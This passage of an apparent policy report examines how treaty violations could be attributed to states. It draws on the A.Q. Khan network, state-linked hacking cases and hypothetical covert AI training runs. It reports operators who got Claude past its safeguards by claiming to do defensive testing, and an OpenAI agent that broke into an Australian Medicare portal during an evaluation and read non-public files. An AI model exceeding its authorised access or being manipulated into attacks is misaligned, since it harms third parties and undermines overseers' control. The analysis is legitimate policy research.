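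A simpler reason to doubt that Pakistan's leaders knew nothing about the nuclear exports to North Korea is that Washington warned them in 1998. Tertrais reports that when Washington learned of the exports, it asked Nawaz Sharif, then prime minister, to stop them. Sharif promised not to transfer nuclear weapons but refused to go further. Some transfers continued until about 2002.

Libya's purchases look the most like private business. Khan and Tahir negotiated in Istanbul, Casablanca and Dubai, and private firms made most of the parts. Tahir told the Malaysian police that centrifuges and uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, had been flown to Libya from Pakistan, but he was repeating what Khan had told him. The IAEA established the gas's route but could not confirm its origin.

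The money is also evidence against a state plan. Tahir described receiving about $3 million from Iran in two briefcases, which he kept in an apartment that Khan used in Dubai. Tahir called the network loose, without a rigid hierarchy. A Carnegie Endowment summary of Steve Coll's reporting for *The New Yorker* identifies greed as the central motive of the network's Western suppliers. Nobody has published an order from Pakistan's government to make any of the sales.

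### Rival accounts of the network

Pakistan has always maintained that the sales were unauthorised, and it has been rebuilding its reputation on that basis. In October 2026, NDTV's *Once Notorious 'Nuke Walmart', Pak Wins Nuclear Watchdog's Nod. India Wary* reported that an IAEA mission had called Pakistan's nuclear security regime robust. The mission reviewed present safeguards, so its finding is not evidence about who approved exports in the 1990s.

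American officials also spoke of individuals. *Pakistan Aided Iran With Centrifuge Technology* (Kerr, 2004) quotes a February 2004 speech in which CIA director George Tenet referred to "Khan's hidden network" and a speech in which President Bush blamed "Khan and his associates".

Independent analysts mostly see the network as part state programme and part private crime. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* calls it a hybrid of state and non-state proliferators. Fitzpatrick (2007), who had just edited a study of the network for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, told the US Congress in *Nuclear Black Markets* that Khan had blurred the line between private criminality and state-authorised activity. Christopher Clary's thesis, summarised in FAS's *A Study of the AQ Khan Network*, describes a severe loss of state control over a network that had grown out of state purchasing.

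"Loss of control" fits the Libyan sales better than the earlier ones. In the North Korean case, officials who were supposed to control Khan may have been helping him. The public evidence best supports a mixed account in which the state built the network, some senior officers knew of certain sales and probably assisted them, and Khan and his dealers made other sales for their own profit.

### Were Khan's acts official?

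Lawyers can attribute some of the sales to Pakistan without settling how far the generals were involved. KRL was a state body working on the country's most important weapons programme, so its acts would count as Pakistan's under Article 4 of the ILC Articles. Article 7 also covers officials who defy their instructions. When the laboratory's director sent its centrifuges abroad, with help from its procurement chief, he used powers and property he had only because of his post. The rogue-scientist account therefore doesn't answer the charge that these transfers were acts of Pakistan, even if it is entirely true.

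Pakistan's best reply would be that Khan went so far outside his duties that he was acting as a private person. He took money for himself, and selling to Iran was not part of his job running a laboratory. But the Mexican officers in the *Caire* case were also trying to enrich themselves, and Mexico was still responsible for what they did under cover of their rank.

Pakistan's denial is stronger for the parts made in Malaysia. SCOPE, the private company that made them, began shipping to Dubai in December 2002, after Khan had lost his post at KRL in March 2001 and become a government adviser. There is no evidence that Pakistan instructed or directed SCOPE, or knew it existed. Pakistan would be responsible for those parts only if Khan had ordered them on the government's behalf, and the evidence for that is thin. The weapon documents also reached Libya after Khan had left the laboratory, but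 if they came from the laboratory's files, Pakistan could still have failed to guard them.

### Which states broke which promises

A state is responsible for conduct attributed to it only if that conduct breaches one of the state's obligations. Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so the treaty did not forbid it to sell centrifuges. Article 16 of the ILC Articles makes a state responsible for knowingly helping another state's wrongful act, but only if the act would also be wrongful for the helping state. Libya broke the NPT by seeking a bomb, but Article 16 does not cover Pakistan's help because the treaty did not bind Pakistan.

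In 1984 and 1990, Pakistan gave the United States written assurances about its nuclear conduct. Such a promise can bind a state if its leaders intended it to. Only the United States could easily have complained of a breach, and it chose not to.

The buyers had clearer obligations. Libya had accepted IAEA inspections in 1980 and then failed to report importing uranium and building a centrifuge facility. It later confirmed that it had been seeking nuclear weapons, which the NPT forbade it to acquire. Iran concealed its centrifuge programme from inspectors for 18 years, and the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance in 2005. North Korea had agreed with South Korea in 1992 not to possess enrichment facilities.

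The responsibility of the states where the middlemen worked is less certain. Article III of the NPT restricts the supply of equipment specially designed to produce bomb material, so the Malaysian police read the treaty too narrowly when they argued that it controls nuclear materials but not equipment such as centrifuge components. But Article III restricts what the parties themselves provide, and does not directly address how closely they must police a private factory. Malaysia's law did not cover the centrifuge parts, and Fitzpatrick notes that the network broke no law in some of the countries Khan used.

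An AI agreement would have the same gap if a non-member's laboratory sold a forbidden model to a member. The drafters could narrow it by requiring every member to report offers of such models, so that each sale would depend on a member government breaking its duty to report.

### Why Washington blamed one man

Pakistan was useful to the United States during the 1980s war in Afghanistan and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. ORF America's *The collective complicity for AQ Khan* argues that Washington therefore made only modest efforts for many years against Pakistan's nuclear programme and exports. In 2003 the Bush administration promised Pakistan $3 billion in aid. American law restricts aid to countries that supply enrichment equipment without international safeguards, so an official finding against Pakistan's government would have put the money and the alliance at risk. Six weeks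 after Khan's pardon, the United States announced it would make Pakistan a major non-NATO ally.

Washington also needed information that only Pakistan could provide. Pakistani officials questioned Khan and passed on some of his answers. In May 2005 they gave the IAEA centrifuge components, which helped inspectors confirm that traces of enriched uranium in Libya had come from foreign equipment. Pakistan might have refused this help if it had been formally accused.

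The United States had settled a similar dispute in 1996, after China denied that its government had known about a state-owned company's sale of ring magnets to Khan's laboratory.

The bargain let Pakistan decide what foreign investigators could learn, and in May 2006 its Foreign Office declared the matter closed. After that, outsiders could not check whether the network had other customers or which officers had helped it. Fitzpatrick counted about 40 publicly identified associates of Khan, of whom only a handful were in prison in 2007. No one had faced prosecution in Pakistan. He thought this was too weak a deterrent.

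Courts elsewhere did somewhat better. Gerhard Wisser, one of the South African dealers, pleaded guilty in 2007, a German court convicted Lerch in 2008, and a Swiss court convicted the three Tinners in 2012. By then the Swiss government had destroyed many of the files in the Tinner case because they included nuclear weapon designs. The same problem could arise with a forbidden AI model, since the best evidence of what a smuggler delivered might be a working copy, which courts would not want to keep.

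Accepting the denial may have been defensible in February 2004, when stopping the sales mattered most. Washington could have accepted it on the condition that its investigators see Khan by a set date. Without that deadline, Pakistan had little reason to offer more once the aid was flowing.

### From the network to Resolution 1540

Bush had asked the Security Council in September 2003 for a resolution against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, shortly before the seizure at Taranto. The exposure of the network then showed governments how much private dealers could do in countries with weak export laws, and Bush pressed for the resolution again in the week after Khan's pardon. On 28 April 2004 the Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control such private activity. Pakistan, then an elected member, voted in favour.

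The resolution fit the account that Pakistan and the United States had given, because it dealt with people acting without a state's lawful authority. It would have closed the gap in Malaysian law, but it did not apply to earlier sales and could do little about a government whose own officers were helping the smugglers. Fitzpatrick praised it for making states responsible for what leaves their borders, but three years later he described the follow-through as feeble "to the point of negligence". He thought its major defect was that nobody had been assigned to verify compliance, and suggested that the IAEA do it.

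### How an AI case would compare

A forbidden AI project could depend on a similar mix of specialised parts, experts with inside knowledge, and dealers in countries that each see only part of the business. Khan's purchases for Pakistan's programme also gave him cover, because a supplier or customs officer could assume that an unusual order was state business. An AI researcher who buys chips for a government laboratory would have the same cover.

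AI hardware would be easier to recognise than centrifuge parts. SCOPE's staff could believe they were making oil equipment, but a rack of Nvidia servers is hard to mistake for anything else. A seller could therefore plead ignorance only about the buyer, as in the Southeast Asian cases.

Software transfers are harder to detect than hardware transfers. If Khan sent 500 centrifuges to Iran, KRL had 500 fewer, and an honest audit might have found the gap. A researcher who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a government could more plausibly claim it noticed nothing. Whether it had met its duty of care would then depend on whether it required laboratories to record who opened the files. The IAEA saw the start of this problem in Libya, where much of the network's sensitive information, including weapon designs, was in electronic form and easy to pass on.

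A copied model would also be useful much sooner than Khan's centrifuges were. Libyan officials first met Khan in January 1984, but Libya did not get one of his centrifuges to work until October 2000, and it gave up three years later without enriching any uranium. Investigators therefore had time to watch the network before they acted. Someone who stole a finished model could run it within days on a modest number of chips, and the company in the warehouse would need only six weeks to train a new one.

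The most important legal difference between Khan's case and the theft of an AI model may be the thief's employer. Pakistan is responsible for Khan's exports because he directed a state laboratory. Most people with access to the most advanced models work for private companies, so the same rules would seldom apply to them.

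## Hackers working for states: the law and practice of cyber attribution

A.Q. Khan ran a state laboratory, which makes it possible to attribute many of his exports to Pakistan, but hackers often have no official post. They may draw a salary from a state's intelligence agency, sell to the agency, live undisturbed on the state's territory or share its views, and a victim who sees only the break-in can rarely tell which. Governments have accused each other of being behind such hacks for almost 20 years, and their practice is a useful guide to how disputes under an AI agreement might go.

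### Officers, patriots and tolerated criminals

Attribution is simplest when the state employs the hackers. In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya entered Ukrainian companies through tax software, spread to firms around the world and caused damage that the White House later estimated at about $10 billion. In 2020 the United States indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over this and other attacks. If the charges are right, NotPetya was Russia's own act under Article 4 of the ILC Articles because the officers belonged to a state organ, and no one would need to prove that the Kremlin ordered it.

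Patriotic volunteers are at the other extreme. In April 2007 Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, and floods of traffic then knocked government, bank and news websites offline. The foreign minister wrote that Russia was attacking Estonia, but Mačák recounts that another member of the government soon admitted to lacking evidence against the Russian authorities. In 2009 an activist in Nashi, a pro-Kremlin youth movement, said he and some friends had taken part. Sharing a government's views does not make someone its agent, so on that evidence the attacks were not Russia's act. Estonia had a stronger complaint about Russia's refusal to help Estonian prosecutors trace the attackers, because Russian officials made that decision.

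Criminals whom a government leaves alone fall between these extremes. REvil, a Russian-speaking gang, encrypted companies' files and demanded payment to unlock them. Its software checked computers' language settings and skipped those set to Russian, so Russian police had little reason to pursue the gang. In July 2021 the gang's attack through the American software firm Kaseya hit up to 1,500 businesses. President Biden told Vladimir Putin that he expected Russia to act against such gangs even if the state did not sponsor them. The following January Russia's security service, the FSB, searched 25 addresses and detained 14 people, saying it had acted on an American request.

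The raids are evidence that Russia could have acted earlier, because a government that can find a gang within six months of a complaint would struggle to argue that it had no means of stopping it. But they are not evidence that Russia directed the gang.

A group's tie to the state can also change. Britain's National Crime Agency said in 2024 that Russian intelligence had tasked another gang, Evil Corp, with operations against NATO countries before 2019. Because a gang may rob a bank for itself one month and steal documents for an intelligence officer the next, an accuser has to establish the tie for each operation.

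### i-Soon, a hacking contractor

The best-documented contractor is i-Soon, a Chinese company that sold hacking services to the police and intelligence agencies. In February 2024 somebody posted hundreds of its internal files online, including contracts, product manuals and staff chats. The files showed managers seeking police contracts and employees complaining about low pay. Two employees told the Associated Press that the company and the police were investigating the leak, which is good evidence that the files were real.

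The United States brought charges a year later, according to SecurityWeek's *US Indicts China’s iSoon ‘Hackers-for-Hire’ Operatives*. The US Justice Department's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* (2025) lists the defendants as eight i-Soon employees, two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security and two freelance hackers. Prosecutors say that i-Soon sometimes broke into accounts at the request of that ministry or of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and at other times chose its own targets and then offered the stolen data for sale. Its customers included at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries, in at least 31 provinces and municipalities. It charged about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it opened.

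The two ways of working have different legal results. A request from a ministry bureau, once accepted and paid for, is an instruction under Article 8, so the break-in would be China's act. This would be true even if the bureau was provincial and Beijing knew nothing, because local bodies are also state organs.

When i-Soon hacked first and looked for a buyer afterwards, nobody had instructed it to hack. An accuser might argue that China adopted the thefts by buying the data, but adoption must be clear and unequivocal, and a secret purchase fits that standard poorly. The accuser could also call the regular purchases a form of direction by inducement, though few courts have considered that standard. According to Mačák, the law of state responsibility fails to regulate instigation, meaning encouragement that stops short of an instruction. A ministry that always pays for stolen inboxes without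 ordering the thefts fits this gap well.

The American prosecutors also say that hackers who worked without a guaranteed buyer broke into more systems than the ministries wanted, and sold other buyers what the ministries did not take. The state's arm's-length arrangement thus increased the harm and made most of it harder to attribute.

Governments use indictments partly to publish evidence. An indictment gives names, dates and prices, which outsiders can compare with other sources such as the leaked files. A 2024 US indictment described a closer arrangement with the state than i-Soon's. According to the US Justice Department's *Seven Hackers Associated with Chinese Government Charged with Computer Intrusions*, the defendants belonged to a group known as APT31 and served the Ministry of State Security's intelligence aims. Prosecutors said a provincial branch of the ministry had set up the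 company the defendants worked through. If so, China could not deny responsibility by pointing to the company's separate identity, as it might with i-Soon.

Indictments are weaker evidence when the defendants are out of reach, because no defence lawyer tests the allegations. All 12 people charged in the i-Soon announcement were at large. Prosecutors also choose which evidence to include, and intelligence agencies may withhold intercepted messages that would settle the matter.

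### The Tallinn Manual and espionage

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is the best-known account of how international law applies to hacking. A group of international lawyers wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. The manual is not legally binding, and on attribution it follows the ILC Articles, including the effective control test.

The manual's rule on due diligence is more contested. Under it, a state must not allow its territory to be used for hacking that affects another state's rights and has serious adverse consequences for it. The lawyers thought a state had this duty if it knew or should have known about the operation, and that it then had to take all feasible measures to stop the hacking. They rejected a general duty to monitor networks or to prevent attacks that nobody had yet planned. On this view, Russia had to act once it learned about REvil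 but did not have to search for gangs it had no reason to suspect.

The lawyers agreed that spying by computer in peacetime does not in itself break international law, although the way it is done might. Even if a victim proved that a Chinese ministry ordered the contractor i-Soon to copy a foreign ministry's email, it could therefore have no clear breach to complain of. This helps explain why governments respond with prosecutions and sanctions under their own laws.

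### The UN norms and the dispute over due diligence

In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for states' use of information technology. Their report said that states "must not" use proxies, such as hired hackers, to commit wrongful acts, but only that they "should" seek to ensure that others do not use their territory for such acts. It added that showing an attack came from a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute it to that state, and that governments should substantiate their accusations.

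A second group, with experts from 25 governments, gave more detailed guidance in 2021. It said that a state that learns of wrongful activity on its territory should take reasonable steps to end it, but need not monitor everything. The victim should notify the state from which the activity appears to come. That state can acknowledge the notice without accepting the facts in it, and the notice does not by itself imply that the state is responsible. The two governments can therefore begin cooperating before they agree on who was to blame.

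Governments disagree about whether the duty of due diligence behind these norms is legally binding in cyberspace. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan accept that it is, as do the African Union and the European Union in common positions from 2024. Britain, Israel and New Zealand doubt that customary law yet contains a specific rule requiring it. Britain points out that states chose to describe it as a voluntary norm.

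That choice limits what Britain can say about contractors. The UK government's *UK clamps down on China-based companies for reckless and irresponsible activity* (2025) announced sanctions on i-Soon and another Chinese firm. In it, ministers complained that the attacks went against "agreed UN cyber principles". They did not accuse China of breaching a legal duty to stop the companies, which would have been hard to do while doubting that the duty exists.

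In July 2025 a working group open to all UN members adopted its final report and agreed to replace a series of temporary groups with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which was to start work in 2026. The forum works by consensus, so either side of the due diligence dispute can block a decision on the question. It has no power to investigate an attack or decide who carried it out, which leaves attribution to individual governments.

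### What governments claim in public

No rule of international law clearly obliges a government to publish its evidence when it accuses another. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, said in 2018 that no such obligation existed, while Russia and China tend to cite the 2015 UN expert report, which said such accusations should be substantiated. Accusers have developed other ways to make their claims credible.

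States can attribute hacking jointly. In August 2025 agencies from 13 countries linked three Chinese technology firms to hacking that partly overlaps with a campaign known as Salt Typhoon. The hackers had been breaking into telecommunications, transport, hotel and military networks around the world since at least 2021. America's electronic intelligence agency, the NSA, described the hackers as sponsored by the Chinese government and said that the firms supplied products and services to the Ministry of State Security and the army. Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, said in *UK and allies expose China-based technology companies for enabling global cyber campaign* (2025) that the firms belonged to a commercial "ecosystem" with links to Chinese intelligence.

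Agreement among 13 governments makes simple error or invention less likely, but they are the United States and 12 of its allies or partners, and some may have relied on intelligence that others gave them. None of the phrases the governments used would meet the legal test. A firm can sell services to an intelligence agency without hacking on its instructions, and *Nicaragua* held that even heavy sponsorship was not enough. The US Treasury made a more specific claim when it sanctioned one of the three firms, Sichuan Juxinhe, in January 2025. It alleged that the firm was directly involved in Salt Typhoon, according to Decipher's *US gov links private Chinese firms to Salt Typhoon hacks* (2025). But the firm's involvement leaves open who gave the orders.

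Governments also say how confident they are in an attribution. British analysts use "almost certain" to mean a probability of at least about 95 per cent. In 2018 Britain said that the Russian military was almost certainly responsible for NotPetya. In December 2025 it said it was almost certain that China's private hacking industry "supports Chinese state-linked cyber operations". Britain expressed the same confidence both times, but the second accusation was less serious because it described an industry's relationship with a government rather than naming a state organ as the attacker.

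The European Union went further in separating the firm from the state. In March 2026 EU governments imposed sanctions on i-Soon, its two founders and Integrity Technology Group. They said hackers had used Integrity's products to reach at least 65,600 internet-connected devices in six member countries. The reasons given in the Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Regulation implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/796 concerning restrictive measures against cyber-attacks* (2026) describe i-Soon as a company that broke into systems and sold classified information, but do not identify a Chinese government customer. The French Foreign Ministry's *Cybersecurity* (2026) presents the measures as action against a "private cyber offensive ecosystem".

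This caution has a legal basis. The EU's sanctions system separates measures against a person or company from the attribution of an attack to a state, which each member government decides for itself. The 27 governments could therefore act against i-Soon without agreeing on China's role. But a government that buys from several contractors may not care much if one of them loses its European assets.

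Sanctioning Chinese cyber firms does not seem to have kept European governments out of a dispute with Beijing either, judging by China's reaction to similar British measures. Free Malaysia Today's *Beijing protests political UK sanctions on Chinese cyber firms* (2025) reports that China complained to British officials in Beijing and London and accused Britain of "political manipulation".

### A company accuses a state

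Technology companies now make such accusations too. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the American AI developer Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Anthropic's Claude model against about 30 organisations that September and had broken into a handful. A shorter summary published alongside the report said that the company had "high confidence" in this attribution. The operators persuaded the model that it was doing defensive testing for security firms. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

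in this attribution, in a shorter summary that Anthropic published alongside the report.

The report gave no grounds for naming China. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, gave some in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and the targets matched the aims of the Ministry of State Security. The operators also worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he could not disclose.

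The i-Soon case shows the limits of these clues. Office hours suggest a salaried team in China, but a contractor's employees keep office hours too. The ministry may have chosen the targets that interest it, or a company may have guessed what the ministry would buy. The infrastructure overlaps are probably the strongest clue, though their weight depends on details that Klein did not give. Together the clues make a Chinese link plausible but provide little evidence of who gave the instructions.

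Outsiders could check almost none of this. Anthropic notified the organisations it knew to be affected, which could search their own systems, and shared technical indicators privately with partners. But it published no internet addresses, file signatures or other traces for independent researchers to check. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security specialist who complained that little in the report was verifiable. SC Media noted that no government agency had publicly corroborated the attribution at that point, but added that this did not make it wrong.

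Anthropic had a reason to withhold details, since publishing indicators helps hackers learn what gave them away. It also had interests of its own. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that regulators would restrict its open-source competitors. Later attributions were more cautious. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, attributes the operation to an actor with a "likely China nexus". By September 2026 Anthropic was calling it "a suspected state-sponsored campaign".

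That phrase comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which handles a Russian case better. The company said its attribution was consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It published indicators and noted that Microsoft had described the same technique, hijacking hotel Wi-Fi, two months earlier, so researchers could compare the two companies' accounts. Anthropic also warned that sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an operation, because AI lets individuals do what once took a well-funded team.

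### An OpenAI agent in an Australian portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI AI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had given it a research question about medical spending during an internal evaluation. The agent ran its own commands on the server, read non-public files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

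The company had identified the incident by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a public address for security tips. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of official messages to reconstruct what followed. Staff saw the email the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office learned of it on 19 September.

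Australia dealt with OpenAI directly. Its signals intelligence agency asked the company for more context and arranged a call with the company's security team in San Francisco. The portal's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "obviously unacceptable" and complained about the late notice.

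A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in October. Sam Altman, its head, declined to appear, but its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew in and apologised, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that Kwon promised to notify victims immediately in future and supported mandatory disclosure. The government was considering whether to require disclosure and whether OpenAI had broken Australian law, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

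Australia does not appear to have held the United States responsible, and its case would have been weak. OpenAI is a private company, and nothing suggests that an American official ordered the test or knew about it. OpenAI's contract with the Defense Department does not change that, because the contract would have to cover this conduct to make the United States responsible. A claim based on due diligence would also have failed by the Tallinn lawyers' standard, because the intrusion was over long before Washington could have stopped it and Australia's deputy prime minister called its impact "relatively minor".

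The argument would be stronger for later incidents. In July the press reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. After that, the US government had reason to know that such tests could go wrong. Kwon told the committee that another agent had hacked a New South Wales government system about a week before the hearing. If a similar breach did serious damage abroad, the victim could ask what American regulators had done since July.

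### Lessons for an AI agreement

An AI agreement could borrow the practice of grading confidence if each claim got its own grade. For the warehouse in B, a verification body might be almost certain that the run took place, fairly confident that the company from A carried it out, and unsure whether A's government knew. A single grade for "A's violation" would repeat the problem with Britain's "almost certain". Joint statements would also help, and would persuade more governments if the signatories were not all allies.

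The 2021 experts' notification procedure would also work for AI. A member could send B the warehouse's address, and B could acknowledge the notice and send inspectors without admitting anything. The agreement should go further than the *Tallinn Manual* on prevention, because a duty that begins when officials learn of an operation would do little about training runs that nobody had looked for.

The i-Soon purchases point to another gap. A ministry could let companies know that it would pay well for a model above the cap, then wait for one to be offered. Under the general rules, the ministry might not be responsible for any of the training runs. The agreement should therefore bar governments from buying or using a forbidden model, whoever trained it and whether or not anyone ordered it.

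In one respect, attribution would be more useful under an AI agreement than it is for hacking. Espionage may not breach international law even when a state is proven to have ordered it, but a member proven to have ordered a training run above the cap would be in breach.

Evidence of a covert training run would be harder to find than evidence of a hack. A hack has a victim with damaged or copied files, server logs and a reason to complain. Hackers also tend to reuse tools and servers, so investigators can compare one operation with the last. A covert training run takes nothing from anyone and may happen only once. It leaves traces such as power use, chip purchases and employees' memories, but outsiders may never come across them. Anthropic could study GTG-1002 because the hackers used its service, and a cloud provider might similarly notice a customer's forbidden run. But if a company trained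 on its own smuggled chips, no outside provider would see the run.

Even a hack may go undiscovered by the victim state. In the Medicare case, Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it. If a company conducts a covert run, its own staff may be the only people able to report it.

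## Weighing the evidence when a government denies involvement

Suppose one of the company's engineers reports the training run in B. Inspectors find 2,000 chips in the warehouse with a half-trained model on them, and B's government says it knew nothing about the run. The government may have ordered it, known about it and not stopped it, or been unaware of it. Each explanation supports a different legal charge, but in the first weeks the same evidence can fit all three.

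### How governments prepare a denial

Plausible deniability is an arrangement that lets a government deny its part in an act without anyone being able to clearly disprove the denial. In a 1948 directive, the US National Security Council told officials to plan covert operations so that, if one was discovered, the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility".

Governments commonly hide their role by using an intermediary who might have committed the act anyway. RUSI's *Covert Wars, Criminal Gangs, and the ‘New Threat’ Environment* describes how states use criminals like this. In January 2024, for example, the US Justice Department charged three men over a murder-for-hire plot against an Iranian dissident and his companion. According to RUSI, Iran's intelligence ministry had developed the plot. An AI company would be better cover than a gang because it has its own reasons to want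 a powerful model, whereas police who arrest a hired gunman with no connection to his victim will ask who paid him.

Officials can also avoid putting orders in writing, or even in plain words. In 1975, a US Senate committee investigating CIA plots to kill Fidel Castro could not establish whether any president had authorised them, and it criticised officials' use of euphemisms. Sometimes subordinates protect a leader by telling him nothing. John Poindexter, Ronald Reagan's former national security adviser, testified in 1987 that he had deliberately not told the president that profits from arms sales to Iran were funding the contras, so that Reagan could deny knowing. Such a denial is no legal defence for the state even if it is true, because Poindexter's official acts counted as those of the United States whatever the president knew.

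A government leaves even less written evidence when it fails to enforce a law. If State B wanted the training run to continue, it might only have to keep an inspector's post vacant. Poor governments also leave posts vacant, so investigators should ask whether the gaps in enforcement are selective. If B's inspectors had closed five small illegal clusters in a year but twice dropped inquiries into the warehouse, a staff shortage would be a weak explanation.

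A denial also works only if other governments are willing to accept it. Mačák recounts that in the late 1990s American investigators traced a huge theft of data from government networks to the Russian government, but the United States had still not officially accused Russia by 2016. It also had reasons to accept Pakistan's account of A.Q. Khan's sales. Members of an AI agreement might likewise prefer B's story if they depended on B for trade or chips, so their silence would be poor evidence that the story was true.

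### Denials that few people believe

Many denials are implausible. *Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) argues that leaders increasingly embrace "implausible deniability", in which outsiders can see who is responsible but the government does not admit it. In early 2014 soldiers without insignia took control of Crimea, and Russia at first denied involvement. Vladimir Putin acknowledged that Russian troops had been involved in April, after Russia had annexed the peninsula. The denial fooled few foreign governments, but it gave hesitant ones a reason to wait.

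Chicago Policy Review's *Misperceptions of Covert Action*, a summary of Cormac and Aldrich's article, notes that states have historically gone unpunished for covert operations. De Buchet's *Crisis of Secrecy* (2025) argues that better attribution has strengthened NATO's collective response to Russia, but that Russia has adapted by exploiting the ambiguity of operations it does not acknowledge even though others can identify them.

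Governments that deny involvement may also be speaking mainly to people at home. Duffield (2024), in *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, argues that covert action serves the stories about security threats that matter to the audiences a government depends on for power. If so, a denial can be useful even when no foreign ministry believes it.

Investigators should be careful about concluding that a badly hidden project must be private because a government would have hidden it better. A government might hide its project badly on purpose, so that rivals suspect it has a powerful model but it avoids the penalties that would follow an admission.

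### Unwilling or unable

In a 1988 article on diplomacy and domestic politics, the political scientist Robert Putnam distinguished voluntary from involuntary defection. A government defects voluntarily when it breaks an agreement for its own gain. It defects involuntarily when it wants to keep its promise but cannot get the necessary support at home. Putnam was mainly concerned with ratification, as when Woodrow Wilson signed the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 and the US Senate rejected it. The idea also fits a government whose parliament will not pay for inspectors, or whose companies are too powerful for it to control.

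A government that is cheating has reason to claim that it was too weak to stop the violation. Other treaty members can test this claim by offering inspectors, equipment and money. A government that lacks these has more reason to accept them than one that is protecting the project. A refusal would not prove cheating, because governments also turn away foreign inspectors to protect military secrets or their standing at home.

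Scholars disagree about how often states break treaties on purpose. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in 1993 that most violations come from unclear wording, limited capacity or the time it takes to make changes at home. The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in 1996 that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little of them. The reply has more force for an AI agreement, which would require companies and governments to give up something very valuable, so investigators should not start by assuming that a violation was an accident.

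### Standards of proof

As Mačák notes, the International Law Commission left evidence and proof outside the scope of its articles on state responsibility. How much evidence an accuser needs therefore depends on who is deciding and how serious the charge is.

*Corfu Channel* is the leading case on proving what a government knew. The ICJ let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the territory, but the inferences had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt". Two groups of facts led the Court to conclude that Albania knew about the minelaying in its waters. Naval experts the Court sent to the coast reported that lookouts keeping a normal watch must have noticed anyone laying the mines. After the minefield was discovered, Albania also protested strongly about the British fleet's activities but not about the minelaying, and it opened no judicial investigation. A government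 that had just learned of a stranger's mines in its waters would have had good reason to protest the minelaying and investigate it.

The burden of proof stayed with Britain, so accusers in the warehouse case would have to show more than that the run took place in B. They would need facts that together made B's ignorance an unreasonable explanation, such as a customs record, an unanswered warning and an official's visit to the site.

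In *Bosnian Genocide*, the ICJ required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, and applied the same standard to whether the acts were attributable to Serbia. For the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. The Court declined Bosnia's request to obtain defence council records that Serbia had redacted, a decision its vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, criticised in his dissent. The ruling is discouraging for accusers, because they would expect to find proof of an order in a government's own files.

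The Court was also strict in the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, in which the United States blamed Iran for a mine that had damaged an American warship in 1988. Other mines in the area had serial numbers that matched Iranian ones. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

A tribunal might require stronger evidence for a charge that a government secretly tried to build superintelligence than for a charge of an unlicensed training run. The drafters of an AI agreement could remove this uncertainty by setting a standard of proof for each charge, with a lower one for failures to inspect, report or respond.

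Intelligence agencies do not have to meet a court's standard of proof before they advise a government. American analysts use words such as "likely" (roughly 55 to 80 per cent) for the probability that a statement is true. Separately, they use high, moderate or low confidence to describe the quality of the information and reasoning behind the judgment. An agency can therefore say with low confidence that a government probably ordered a training run, so one new source could change its assessment.

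Agencies can have different levels of confidence in the same conclusion. In January 2017 the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that the Russian government had tried to help Donald Trump's election chances by discrediting his opponent, while the NSA had only moderate confidence. A verification body should record such differences, because publishing one agreed grade would hide them.

### The reporting test

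Baker and colleagues suggest a way to gather evidence of complicity without seeing a government's files. They reason that a cloud provider or host government should notice a violation on its own machines or territory before an international verifier does. Reporting the violation could indicate that the reported party is complicit, while failing to report it could indicate that the provider or host government is.

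The test would work better if every party had to report directly to the verification body. Suppose the company had rented its chips from a cloud provider in B. If the provider reported only to B's regulator, and the regulator did nothing, outsiders might blame the provider for the silence. A dated copy of the report, sent to the verification body, would show who knew what, and when.

The argument depends on the host seeing the violation first, which often does not happen. American officials began investigating Megaspeed before Singapore's police did. B's officials may never have noticed the warehouse, in which case their silence is evidence only of poor inspection. Engineers inside the company would know far earlier than either government.

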